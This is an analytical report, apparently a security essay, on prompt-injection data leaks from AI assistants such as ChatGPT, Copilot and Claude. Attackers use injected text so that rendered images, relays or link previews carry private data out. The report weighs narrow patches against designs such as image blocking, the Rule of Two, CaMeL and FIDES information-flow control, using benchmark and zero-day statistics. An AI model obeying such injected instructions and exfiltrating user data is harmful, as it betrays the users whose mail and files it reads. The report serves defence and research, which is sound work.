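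Detection is still useful as a second layer, and trained models are better at it than the browser filters were. But the warning about side effects still applies. Willison describes Rehberger's attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in auto mode, where a classifier decides which commands may run. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked its command to do so after letting the program start.

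Web developers can fix the problem at its source by escaping text properly, and a Content Security Policy then matters only if someone makes a mistake. AI vendors have no equivalent defence, so their controls on images, links and other requests have to work even when an attacker has chosen every word of the answer.

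## What could replace patching, and at what cost?

Several designs can stop a rendering leak even when an attacker has chosen every word of the answer. The simplest keep the page from loading remote images, which causes most users little inconvenience. The most thorough track where each piece of data came from and restrict where it may go. These thorough designs also protect against leaks through email, payments and other tools, but in tests they kept AI agents from finishing many ordinary tasks.

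### No remote images, or none without a click

A vendor can build a renderer that never loads anything from an outside server. It shows captions in place of outside images but still displays charts and pictures made by the vendor's own system. The vendor doesn't have to judge which outside hosts are safe, so this design doesn't rely on the assumption that failed in most of the allowlist cases, that an approved host doesn't pass requests on to others. GitHub took a stricter approach and turned off all images in Copilot Chat.

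How much users lose depends on the product. Programmers rarely need photographs in an answer about code, but someone planning a holiday may want to see the hotel. Even with this design, data can still leak through other routes, including links that the user clicks, previews in messaging apps and any tool that can send data. The vendor also has to apply the rule to every renderer in the product, including the ones for diagrams and developers' logs.

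Anthropic chose a milder version for Claude in 2023. According to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, Rehberger reported the image leak on 12 July and Anthropic closed the report on 26 July. After the fix, Claude loaded markdown images only when users clicked a "Show Image" button. Rehberger called the fix imperfect but agreed that it stopped the automatic leak.

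Loading images only after a click takes the user very little effort and keeps every image available. But it protects only users who can tell a safe image from a dangerous one, which requires inspecting the address and recognising private text in it, possibly encoded. The button only delays the leak for users who click every time. The attacker may also have influenced the answer around the button.

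The button also protected only against leaks through images. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists a leak in Claude's iOS app from December 2024, 17 months after the fix, but doesn't describe how the data got out. Claude has since gained a tool for opening web pages, and the 2026 leak through that tool involved no image, so the button didn't appear.

### Copies made in advance

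A vendor can keep remote images and still avoid the leak if the mail service downloads and stores them when an email arrives. If the assistant later includes one in an answer, the browser loads the stored copy from the vendor's server. The sender's server received its only request before the conversation began, so neither the address nor the timing of that request can reveal anything from the conversation.

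The protection depends mainly on making the copies in advance. GitHub's Camo and Microsoft's Bing also fetched pictures for the browser, but only after the model had read private data and chosen an address. If the copies already exist, only the vendor sees which address the model chose. Copying in advance also closes the gap left in OpenAI's web index, as Lockdown Mode does with stored web pages.

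The vendor pays for storage and for downloading many pictures that nobody will look at. Users may see an outdated picture, and they can't see one that the assistant first encounters during the conversation. Senders also learn that the message reached a working mailbox, even if its owner never opens it. The method does nothing about links or tools, and a stored picture can still be deceptive.

### A frame with no network access

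Browsers can display part of a page in a separate frame with its own restrictions. A vendor could put the whole answer in such a frame and give it a Content Security Policy that permits no outside sources. Any pictures would have to come with the page itself. The sanitizer would no longer have to recognise every notation that can load an image, because the browser would block any request for an outside image. If Cursor had drawn its diagrams inside such a frame, they could not have loaded outside images.

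The vendor must do more engineering to make copying text, resizing and links work properly across the frame's boundary. Maps, videos and other content that needs a connection won't work. The frame also blocks only what its permissions don't allow, as the popups in ChatGPT's HTML preview showed.

Isolation fails in a similar way for tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, an injected instruction can still make the assistant send private data in a plausible message. The sandbox limits which channels the assistant can use but doesn't check what goes through them. Sophos quotes the developers of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, as saying their optional sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary". A vendor therefore has to test whether anything can get out of the sandbox, as Cato did with Copilot's code interpreter.

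### The Rule of Two

The designs so far all block the channel through which data leaves. An attack also needs private data and text from a stranger, the other two parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta", so a design could instead remove either of those. Willison says vendors promptly fixed almost all of the leaks he lists, usually by blocking the outgoing channel. But people increasingly connect their own assistants to tools from several makers. One tool may read email while another can make web requests, and no single vendor controls the combination.

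Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of the following properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties must start a new session with an empty context or work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes harmful actions that send no data, such as deleting a file.

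Meta applies the rule to an email assistant in three ways. The assistant can read only messages from trusted senders, which removes A. It can run in a test environment without the user's real mailbox, which removes B. Or it can read everything but send email only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft, which removes C. For a travel assistant, Meta suggests allowing only web addresses that came from trusted sources, and none that the assistant wrote.

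An agent can also change configuration partway through a task. In Meta's example, the agent first researches on the open web without access to private data, then permanently loses outside communication before it opens internal systems. Copying pictures in advance follows the same order. The agent may still have picked up malicious instructions during its research, but it can no longer send out any private data it sees afterward.

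The rule is easy to understand, and developers can apply it early in a product's design. Its main weakness is that some of the restrictions are allowlists. A trusted colleague can forward an attacker's email, and a trusted recipient's address may belong to a service that forwards messages to others. Developers may also overlook a way for data to leave the system. For example, an assistant that "only reads" has property C if its answers can load remote images. Meta acknowledges that users may approve a warning without reading it, and that some useful agents, such as background agents, don't fit the rule well.

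### How CaMeL follows data

The Rule of Two treats a whole session as either exposed or safe, whereas information-flow control works on individual pieces of data. The application labels each piece, passes the label on to anything made from it, and checks the label against a fixed policy before the data leaves. An assistant can then read a stranger's email and a confidential file in the same session without being free to mix them.

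Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) builds on a design with two language models that Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never processes outside text. That text goes to the quarantined model, which has no tools. The quarantined model's output is stored in a named container, which the privileged model can refer to without access to the contents.

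*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that the DeepMind researchers found in this design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an attacker who can edit the notes can make it return a different one. The privileged model then sends the document to that address, even though its plan was correct.

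CaMeL deals with this in four steps.

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model whenever a step needs information from outside text.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. An address extracted from the notes keeps the notes' label.
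4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against a policy. If the recipient's address came from an untrusted source, it can block the email or ask the user.

Neither model takes part in the final check, so an attacker can't get an exception by manipulating a model. But someone has to write and update the policies. The DeepMind researchers list this burden among CaMeL's limitations, along with the risk that users will tire of approval requests and start approving everything.

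### How FIDES uses labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) defines the two labels that Microsoft's FIDES gives every piece of data.

The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. Anything made from both kinds of data is untrusted. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both:

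{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

Two basic rules use these labels. An agent may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced that action. It may send data to a channel only if every recipient is permitted to read that data. The second rule, which protects confidentiality, limits what an attacker can gain from an injection but doesn't stop the injection.

An ordinary agent would soon become useless under the integrity rule, because everything it did after reading one email from a stranger would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the planner, the part of the agent that chooses the next step. If a user asks the agent to send Sam a summary of three emails, the application stores the emails and shows the planner only a placeholder. A quarantined model writes the summary, which goes into another placeholder, and the planner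 tells the messaging tool to send that to Sam. Because the planner never reads the emails, they can't change its choice of tool or recipient, though they can still make the summary wrong.

Sometimes the planner's next step depends on the hidden text, such as whether it contains a meeting request. The application can then restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no. The attacker may control that answer, but one bit is too little to hold an instruction.

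Two of the limits that Costa and colleagues describe matter a lot for rendering leaks. Their standard set-up checks tool calls and treats an answer to the user as harmless. In a chat window that loads remote images, displaying an answer can send data out, so the developer would have to apply the policy to answers too. FIDES also tracks only the data itself, so an outsider who can see which actions the agent takes may still infer a little from them, as with GitHub's signed image addresses.

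### What FIDES cost in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings. They compared it with an ordinary agent, running both with and without the policy checks. The table gives the results with GPT-4o. The task columns show task completion when there was no attack, and the last column covers successful attacks, excluding those the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored.

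| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

With the checks on, FIDES completed about 50% of the tasks on average across the four settings, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted text therefore recovered some of the tasks lost to the policy, but full protection still lowered completion by about 34 percentage points from the unprotected agent's 84%.

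Costa and colleagues call the loss of usefulness modest. They found a gap of only 6.3 points with o1, a stronger model, but that compared agents with the checks turned off. Better models help because many failures came from GPT-4o mixing up placeholders or making unnecessary calls. With the checks on, o1 raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Other failures happen by design, however capable the model is, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids.

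The perfect security result is also less impressive because it depended on knowing the attacks in advance. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real vendor wouldn't know which fields attackers will use, so it would have to distrust more data, and probably complete fewer tasks, or risk missing a field that attackers use.

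### The 2026 follow-ups

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two newer models. Without policy checks, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, completion fell to 37.5% for both models.

Separating the two models seems to have provided most of the protection. Without the policy checks, only 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded. With them, none of 588 did. In this test, the checks removed a risk of less than 1% but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. That may not be worthwhile for an assistant that makes calendar entries, but a bank could reasonably accept it. The benchmark used only nine prepared attacks, and a determined attacker might do better against the version without checks. With only 16 tasks, the completion rates are also uncertain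 by more than 20 percentage points in either direction.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, it could miss what an attacker learns from a step that the program skips, and it didn't cover the code that retries a failed program. CaMeL's guarantees hold only where its tracking works. Vendors had the same problem with image rules that didn't cover every feature.

Their own agent, Randori, can mark particular outside data as acceptable for a particular step, but only while planning, before it has read anything untrusted. With its checks always on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had changed the file. Without these exceptions, Randori blocked that attack, but its task completion rate was 10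 to 13 percentage points lower with the two models tested both ways. The researchers were comparing CaMeL with their own system, but these results suggest that a few well-placed exceptions can recover much of the lost usefulness.

The choice of policy also strongly affects how many tasks an agent can complete. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two policies on AgentDojo, alongside a simple defence that repeats the user's request to the model. With that defence alone, the agent completed 83.7% of tasks and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. Adding a policy based on where data came from reduced task completion to 62.5% and attack success to 0.9%. With a stricter information-flow policy, the agent completed only 33.2% of tasks.

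### Who writes the policies?

Policies take work to write and are hard to transfer from one product to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, tested it without any policies because choosing among the many possible ones would have been arbitrary. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one of its two benchmarks because including it would have meant replacing the core of the defence. *SPA* (2026) warns that detailed policies make the guarantee depend on each tool's rule being correct and complete. A vendor could therefore end up patching policies instead of filters, although a policy that covers every tool call blocks attacks its author never thought of.

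*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage to CaMeL that checks the agent's plan for policy violations, so the model can repair the plan before using any tools. This avoids wasted work, but somebody still has to write the policy.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to write its programs in a restricted form of Scala. Private data arrives in a wrapper, and the compiler rejects any program that could pass the contents to a file or the network. The paper reports no significant loss in task performance. The developer still has to provide safe versions of the tools and decide which data to wrap.

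Data can also lose its label when it changes form. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this may happen when a tool extracts text from an image. It also reports that an audited way to approve blocked content raised the completion of legitimate tasks from 67% to 100%.

### A newsletter under three designs

Suppose a garden centre emails Maria a newsletter about tomato plants, with a photograph stored on the garden centre's server. The email is not malicious. Maria asks her assistant to summarise it.

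If images load only after a click, Maria sees the summary and a button to load the image. When she clicks it, her browser contacts the garden centre's server, which records the time and her IP address, as it would if she had opened the email normally. The image's URL contains nothing private, but Maria would have to inspect it to be sure.

If Maria's mail service copied the photograph when the email arrived at 7:00, she sees it in the summary at 9:00 without clicking anything. The garden centre knows only that a mail service fetched the photograph at 7:00. If the garden centre replaced the photograph at 8:00, Maria still sees the old one.

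With information-flow control, the application treats loading an image as sending data to the image's server. Maria and the garden centre may both read the newsletter, so the confidentiality rule allows the request. Now suppose Maria asks for one summary of the newsletter and a letter from her doctor, and one model reads both. Only Maria may read the result:

{Maria, garden centre} ∩ {Maria, doctor} = {Maria}

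The application blocks the photograph because the garden centre isn't a permitted reader of an answer that draws on the doctor's letter. Maria doesn't see a harmless picture, and she may not understand why it appeared in one summary and not in the other. If the application also enforced the integrity rule on images, it would block the photograph both times, since its address came from a stranger's email.

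Storing a copy of the photograph early is clearly the best of the three options for this task. Information-flow control is worth adopting when the assistant can also send email, make payments or edit files, because a stored photograph does not protect those actions.

### The case for keeping filters

A vendor that adopts a stronger design still has good reasons to keep its filters, one of which is that it can update them quickly. Microsoft says it continually updates Prompt Shields, its injection classifier, as new techniques appear. Retraining a classifier doesn't require labelling a company's documents or rebuilding the product. In a separate account of attacks on Copilot, Microsoft says several reported behaviours no longer occurred when it tried to reproduce them.

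Filters also work with existing products, and they can stop many attacks. In the FIDES tests, a defence called Tool Filter had the model set aside any tools that a task didn't need. Without using labels or policies, it reduced successful attacks from 152 to 20.

Filters can also be used to warn people. Prompt Shields sends alerts to the system a customer's security staff already use, so they can connect a suspicious email with other signs of an attack. A renderer that silently drops an image protects one user but doesn't alert anyone to the attack. The vendor could record requests as well as block them, and probably should.

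Filters may even catch some attacks that information-flow control can't. If a user tells an agent to pay the bill in a file, the labels don't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one, so the policy can only allow all such payments or forbid them all. A classifier might flag the forged bill as unusual.

The usual objection to filters is that an attacker needs only one success. Willison says that stopping 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade" in web security. Adding a second filter helps less than it may seem, because an attacker can keep rewriting a message until it gets past both. Filters that miss 5% and 10% of attacks can therefore together miss more than the 0.5% expected if their failures were unrelated. *APPA* (2026) sensibly treats filters as a valuable extra layer that can't replace control over where data may go.

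Microsoft largely agrees in its published strategy, which advises developers to assume that injections will happen and to design systems that contain them. Microsoft says it has deterministically blocked leaks through markdown images and that it looks for variants of each reported flaw. Where it can't block the harm, it asks for the user's consent. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it.

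The strategy is sound, but SearchLeak and ReLeak later showed that the image blocking was incomplete. In this account, published in July 2025, Microsoft listed FIDES under research for its next generation of defences, not among the protections it already used.

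## When does the record show that patching is no longer enough?

Patching is no longer enough when successive bypasses break the same assumption and the product keeps gaining features that the fix must cover. Both can become clear after two or three bypasses. The number of published leaks is weaker evidence because it depends heavily on how many people are looking for them.

### Variants of known flaws

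The best counts of incomplete patches come from outside AI. Project Zero, a Google research team, tracked zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was available. Most were in browsers, phones and operating systems. The team also counted how many were variants of flaws that vendors already knew about.

*A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) reports that 6 of that year's 24 zero-days were variants. Some attackers had to change only a line or two of code. Stone (2022) counted at least 9 variants among the 18 zero-days known by mid-June 2022, and Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reports 17 out of 41 for the full year.

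The share rose from 25% to 41%, but patches may not have become worse. Google suggests several other possible reasons, including that defenders got better at recognising variants. The rise could also be chance, since samples this small would differ by at least this much nearly one time in five even if the true share had stayed the same.

The 41% is the share of zero-days that were variants, so it also doesn't measure how often patches fail. Suppose vendors patched 2,000 flaws and attackers returned with variants of 17 of them. Fewer than 1% of the patches would have failed in this way, yet variants would still make up 17 of the 41 zero-days.

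According to Stone, the variants arose because vendors often blocked only the route that the reported attack had used. Stone calls a patch complete if it is both correct, meaning nobody can exploit the flaw any more, and comprehensive, meaning it covers every place where the flaw occurs.

Between December 2018 and January 2020, attackers exploited four flaws of the same type in JScript, an old scripting engine in Internet Explorer. Its garbage collector, which frees memory that a program has finished with, failed to track some kinds of variable, so it could free memory that was still in use. Microsoft's September 2019 patch didn't stop even the attack it was meant for. A patch that November corrected the mistake and fixed a close variant, but in January attackers were using another kind of untracked variable. Google attributed all four attacks to the same group, which had used the same method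 each time.

The record can look different when a fix targets a whole class of flaw. In 2021, 13 of Chrome's 14 zero-days involved corrupted memory, and most of those were use-after-free flaws, the same general type as the JScript flaws. Google then added several defences against use-after-free flaws as a class. In 2023, none of Chrome's eight zero-days was a use-after-free flaw, the first such year on record, according to SecurityWeek. Eight is a small number, though, and *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) still lists use-after-free flaws among the main ways into browsers and operating systems in 2025.

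### Does patching use up a system's flaws?

If a program contains a limited number of flaws, patching should eventually make them rare. Ozment and Schechter tested this on the operating system OpenBSD in their 2006 study, *Milk or Wine*.

Ozment and Schechter followed OpenBSD through 15 versions over seven and a half years. In the last version, 61% of the lines of code were unchanged since the study began. Of the vulnerabilities reported during the study, 62% had also been there from the start. The researchers found strong statistical evidence that people were reporting these old flaws less often over time, a sign that OpenBSD's security was improving with age.

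In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable, although developers weren't necessarily writing more secure code. This suggests that much of the improvement came from removing old flaws.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out from the data that people find flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for long periods. This shows that even a real improvement can be hard to detect, not that patching is useless.

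Old code can run out of flaws because nobody is adding to it. A denylist can keep developing new ones if the browser or chat product around it keeps gaining features, as those in the XSS Auditor, ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot cases did. The OpenBSD studies therefore support repeated patching mainly where the set of possible failures is fixed.

### Five signs

The following five signs are this report's own synthesis of the cases and studies, not an established test.

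1. Successive bypasses break the same assumption. Two attacks may look quite different and still both depend on, say, an approved host that passes requests on. If so, the earlier fix dealt with one attack and left its cause in place.
2. Each fix adds an entry and leaves the rule alone. The vendor blocks one more notation or host feature, but anything it hasn't listed still goes through.
3. The set of dangerous forms is open or growing. Nobody can write out everything the filter must catch, or new features keep adding to it.
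4. The checker and the renderer read the text separately. A correct list can then still fail through parser disagreement.
5. One miss causes the full harm. A single successful request can carry a whole email, for instance, and no other defence limits the loss.

By comparison, the clearest example of a denylist that held is the escaping of ordinary text in a web page, such as a name in a paragraph. The application replaces the few characters that HTML uses to begin markup, mainly the opening angle bracket and the ampersand, and leaves all others alone. This is a denylist in its logic, but the HTML standard fixes the set of characters, and new elements or attributes don't enlarge it.

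Google's low XSS numbers fit this, although escaping was only one of the defences behind them. Escaping also works only under certain conditions. For example, the page must declare its character encoding, because some old browsers could otherwise read other characters as angle brackets.

As a shortcut, XSS Auditor skipped requests that lacked certain characters. Its list of characters was incomplete when untrusted text landed inside an existing script, so whether such a list is complete depends on where the text will go.

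### The signs in four cases

Another Copilot leak came between EchoLeak and SearchLeak. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* (2026) describes a preview that appeared in Microsoft 365 Copilot around autumn 2025 and displayed web pages inside the chat. Its sanitizer removed images, on the assumption that nothing else in the page would contact an outside server. But browsers also fetch other parts of a page, and the Content Security Policy was looser for some of these than for images. Data could therefore go straight to an outsider's server, without the Microsoft relay that the other Copilot leaks needed.

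Rehberger reported the problem on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on 5 March 2026. The problem counts as a bypass because it brought back the harm from EchoLeak in the same product. But the preview was new, so one could reasonably call the problem a gap in coverage.

| Sign | XSS Auditor | ChatGPT | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Escaping ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same assumption breaks | Yes: an injected script looks the same in the request and the page | Yes: the choice among approved addresses reveals nothing | Yes: an approved host doesn't pass requests on | No known case |
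| Fixes only add entries | Mostly | No: OpenAI changed the rule several times | Apparently, but Microsoft published few details | No new entries needed |
| Dangerous forms are open or growing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate reading | Partly: the filter used the browser's parser, but servers could alter the text first | No clear case | Yes: the link remover missed a form of link | No, if the software knows where the text will go |
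| One miss causes full harm | Yes | Less so for web addresses since 2025; still possible through new features | Yes, once an attack gets past every layer | Yes |

All the signs that apply to the Auditor were visible by 2014, when Lekies and colleagues published their study of its code. Google removed the filter five years later. Removing it earlier would have left some users without a partial defence, but would also have ended the leaks and false alarms it caused.

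OpenAI's record is better than the number of ChatGPT bypasses suggests, although new features remain the weak point. The company replaced its rule instead of only extending a list, so an attacker who could once extract whole passages through a web address can now usually get about one character per request.

Of the three products, Microsoft 365 Copilot has the strongest case for a redesign now. In June 2026, SearchLeak used a relay, as EchoLeak had. That gave Microsoft good reason to remove every host that could pass on a request, or to stop loading remote images. It may have done so in November, after ReLeak, but it hasn't published the details of that fix.

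Escaping shows only one of the signs, that a single miss causes the full harm, and it still worked. Severity alone is therefore a poor reason to abandon a list, though it makes the other signs more urgent. The growing set of dangerous forms is probably the most important sign, because even careful patching can't complete a list that keeps getting longer.

These judgements are partly circular because the signs come from some of the same cases. A fairer test would be to score several new products before anyone had published a bypass, then see which fixes were later bypassed.

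### Why a long list of leaks proves little

The zero-day count can go up because security got worse or because defenders got better at finding attacks. It can also go down for a bad reason, such as when attackers can succeed with simpler methods. Google therefore warns that little can be learned from the count alone.

The number of zero-days known to have been used in the wild more than doubled in 2021, from 25 to 58. *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022) attributes most of the rise to better detection and disclosure. The number of people and organisations credited with finding zero-days rose from 10 to 20. Twelve of the 58 flaws would probably have been missing from the count if Apple and Google's Android team hadn't begun to label exploited flaws in their security notices.

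Google's 2023 review put the number of zero-days exploited in the wild in 2021 at 69. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) put it at 106, after two Google teams had worked on the count together. The total changed only because of the counting, since all the attacks had happened by the end of 2021.

Security specialists have long disagreed about how much one can infer from a product's history. Christey (2006), in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, argued that a long list of old bugs doesn't show that a product is less secure than others today. Christey preferred to ask who had examined the software, how thoroughly they had done so, and how complex the remaining flaws were. Cowan (2006), in *Re*, replied that past performance is often one of the best predictors available. Cowan thought a product's security changes only when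 something outside disturbs it, such as a new maintainer, and then only gradually.

Cowan's argument gives a reason to expect more Copilot leaks as long as Microsoft keeps the same design. Christey's explains why further ChatGPT leaks can be compatible with progress, if each one needs more preparation and gets less data out. Copilot shows less of this progress. ReLeak needed no click, whereas SearchLeak did.

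The overlap between researchers' findings would be a better guide to how many flaws exist than the total number found. Suppose one team finds ten flaws in a product and another finds eight, including four that the first team also found. If the second team's eight are typical, the first team has found about half of all the flaws, so there are roughly 20. Little overlap would suggest a much larger number. Google reports that it has become common for researchers to find the same zero-days, but notes that researchers who read the same publications tend to get similar ideas. That would increase the overlap and make the estimate of 20 too low. The method also needs complete lists of what each team found, which AI security companies don't publish.

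### A trend test on the Copilot dates

Copilot disclosures may have become more frequent. EchoLeak and the preview flaw were 281 days apart, but the next two gaps were 88 and 171 days. The Laplace trend test is a standard way to check whether events cluster towards the end of a period more than chance would explain.

| Disclosure | Date | Days since EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | 11 June 2025 | 0 |
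| Preview flaw | 19 March 2026 | 281 |
| SearchLeak | 15 June 2026 | 369 |
| ReLeak | 3 December 2026 | 540 |

The date for the preview flaw is that of its official record, MITRE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), and Varonis gives the date for SearchLeak. ReLeak counts once, because only one of its three exits was a bypass of a rendering fix. The formula is

U = (mean event time − T/2) / (T/√(12n))

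where T is the time from the first disclosure to the last and n is the number of disclosures strictly between them. The first and last set the length of the period, so they can't also show where events cluster within it.

Here T is 540 days and n is 2. The mean of 281 and 369 is 325, so the two disclosures came on average 55 days after the midpoint, day 270:

U = (325 − 270) / (540/√24) = 55 / 110.2 ≈ 0.50

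A positive U points to acceleration and a negative one to a slowdown. If enough disclosures arrive at a steady rate, U falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. A value of 0.50 is well inside that range. Two dates picked at random from the same period would average at least as late as the observed average about 32% of the time.

With so few events, the test could hardly have produced a different result. With two disclosures between the first and last, U reaches 1.96 only if their average date falls after day 486, in the last tenth of the period. With only one, U cannot exceed √3, or about 1.73, however late it comes.

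Small decisions about the list also have large effects. Microsoft published at least two other Copilot flaws in 2026 with almost no explanation. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24307* (2026) gives one sentence about faulty input checking for the January flaw, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26164* (2026) gives a similar sentence about command injection for the May flaw. Either could have involved a displayed answer. The table shows how U changes if the list changes, with those two flaws dated to the middle of their months.

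| List of disclosures | n | U |
|---|---|---|
| The four above | 2 | 0.50 |
| Without the preview flaw | 1 | 0.64 |
| With the two unexplained flaws | 4 | 0.40 |
| With one invented disclosure on 19 October 2025 | 3 | −0.11 |
| With ReLeak's three exits entered separately | 4 | 2.08 |

A single disclosure missing from the record could turn the apparent acceleration into a slight slowdown. Counting ReLeak as three events produces a "statistically significant" result, but this misuses the test, which assumes independent events and excludes any on the last day. ReLeak's three exits came from one research project and appeared on the same day.

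The result doesn't show that the rate is steady either. If the true rate of disclosures had doubled halfway through the period, the test would need about 46 events between the first and last to have an even chance of detecting the change. Copilot may never have that many published bypasses. The content of the bypasses is more informative, because two attacks that use the same kind of relay are enough to identify something Microsoft can fix.

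### Attention, rewards and silence

Disclosure records come from people who chose to look for flaws and publish them. *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* (2006), an early analysis of the public catalogue of flaws, describes its data as coming from an "uncontrolled population" of researchers with different goals. A product used by large companies attracts more researchers than an obscure one with the same weaknesses. A famous leak probably attracts even more, as other teams try variations on it.

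Effort also affects the number of fixes. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the web server Apache and 21 for Tomcat, a related server. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them, rather than declining as the easy flaws ran out, as economic models had predicted. A year with few fixes may therefore mean only that fewer people were working on security.

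Bounties, the rewards that vendors pay for reports, also affect the record. Microsoft paid one for the preview flaw, while Google paid nothing for bypasses of the Auditor, so researchers had more reason to report the Copilot problem. Comparing the two totals would therefore be unfair to Microsoft. The record also depends on how the vendor files reports. Rehberger's five reports about the Copilot products became a single CVE number.

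The largest gap in the record is still that it doesn't show how many fixes held. Four known failures would be alarming out of five fixes but fairly reassuring out of 200, and outsiders don't know which total is closer to the truth.

AI made disclosures from 2026 even harder to compare with earlier ones. Rehberger found one gap in the preview's sanitizer by asking Copilot itself to suggest ways to load outside content, and Cato used AI agents to refine its attacks. Attackers have similar help, and Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case in which the company believes an attacker used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. Charrier and colleagues expected AI to speed up both finding and fixing flaws during 2026.

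More published bypasses in 2026 could come from faster searching with AI, even if vendors' patches improved. Faster searching also makes narrow patches less effective, because an attacker can try hundreds of small variations in the time a few used to take. But vendors can run the same search before they release a fix. AI might help them complete a denylist if the set of inputs to block is small and fixed, but if the set is open-ended, it will probably just find the next gap sooner.

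### When a narrow patch is still right

A narrow patch makes sense as a stopgap when data could leak today and a redesign would take months. Stone acknowledges that protecting users quickly can conflict with fixing a flaw comprehensively. Delay can leave users exposed. The chip designer ARM released a repair for a flaw in phone graphics chips in October 2022, and Google found attackers exploiting the flaw in November, but Android didn't include the repair until April 2023. A partial fix could have protected people in the meantime if it had blocked the attack in use.

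A stopgap risks becoming permanent. The Auditor stayed in place for nine years. A vendor can reduce this risk by setting a date for the full repair when it releases the patch. Turning off the leaking feature is often a better stopgap, because the vendor doesn't have to guess which variations an attacker will try. Superhuman and GitHub both did this.

A narrow patch can be the final repair if someone can list every dangerous form from a written specification. The checker should also use the same parser as the renderer. Microsoft's repair of its link remover after EchoLeak may qualify, but only for markdown. SearchLeak used an HTML image, which a complete list of markdown links wouldn't have covered.

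Even a small set needs careful checking. In one iPhone flaw, the original patch set a maximum for a number but no minimum, and attackers later used a variant. Stone advises vendors to find the root cause, search for similar flaws and show the planned fix to the person who reported the problem. That person already knows how the attack works and may notice a missing case before release.

Later changes can also undo a good patch. Apple correctly fixed a flaw in its browser engine, WebKit, in 2013, but a change in 2016 undid the fix, and attackers were exploiting the flaw again by 2022. Vendors can guard against this by automatically testing the original attack and close variants every time they change the product.
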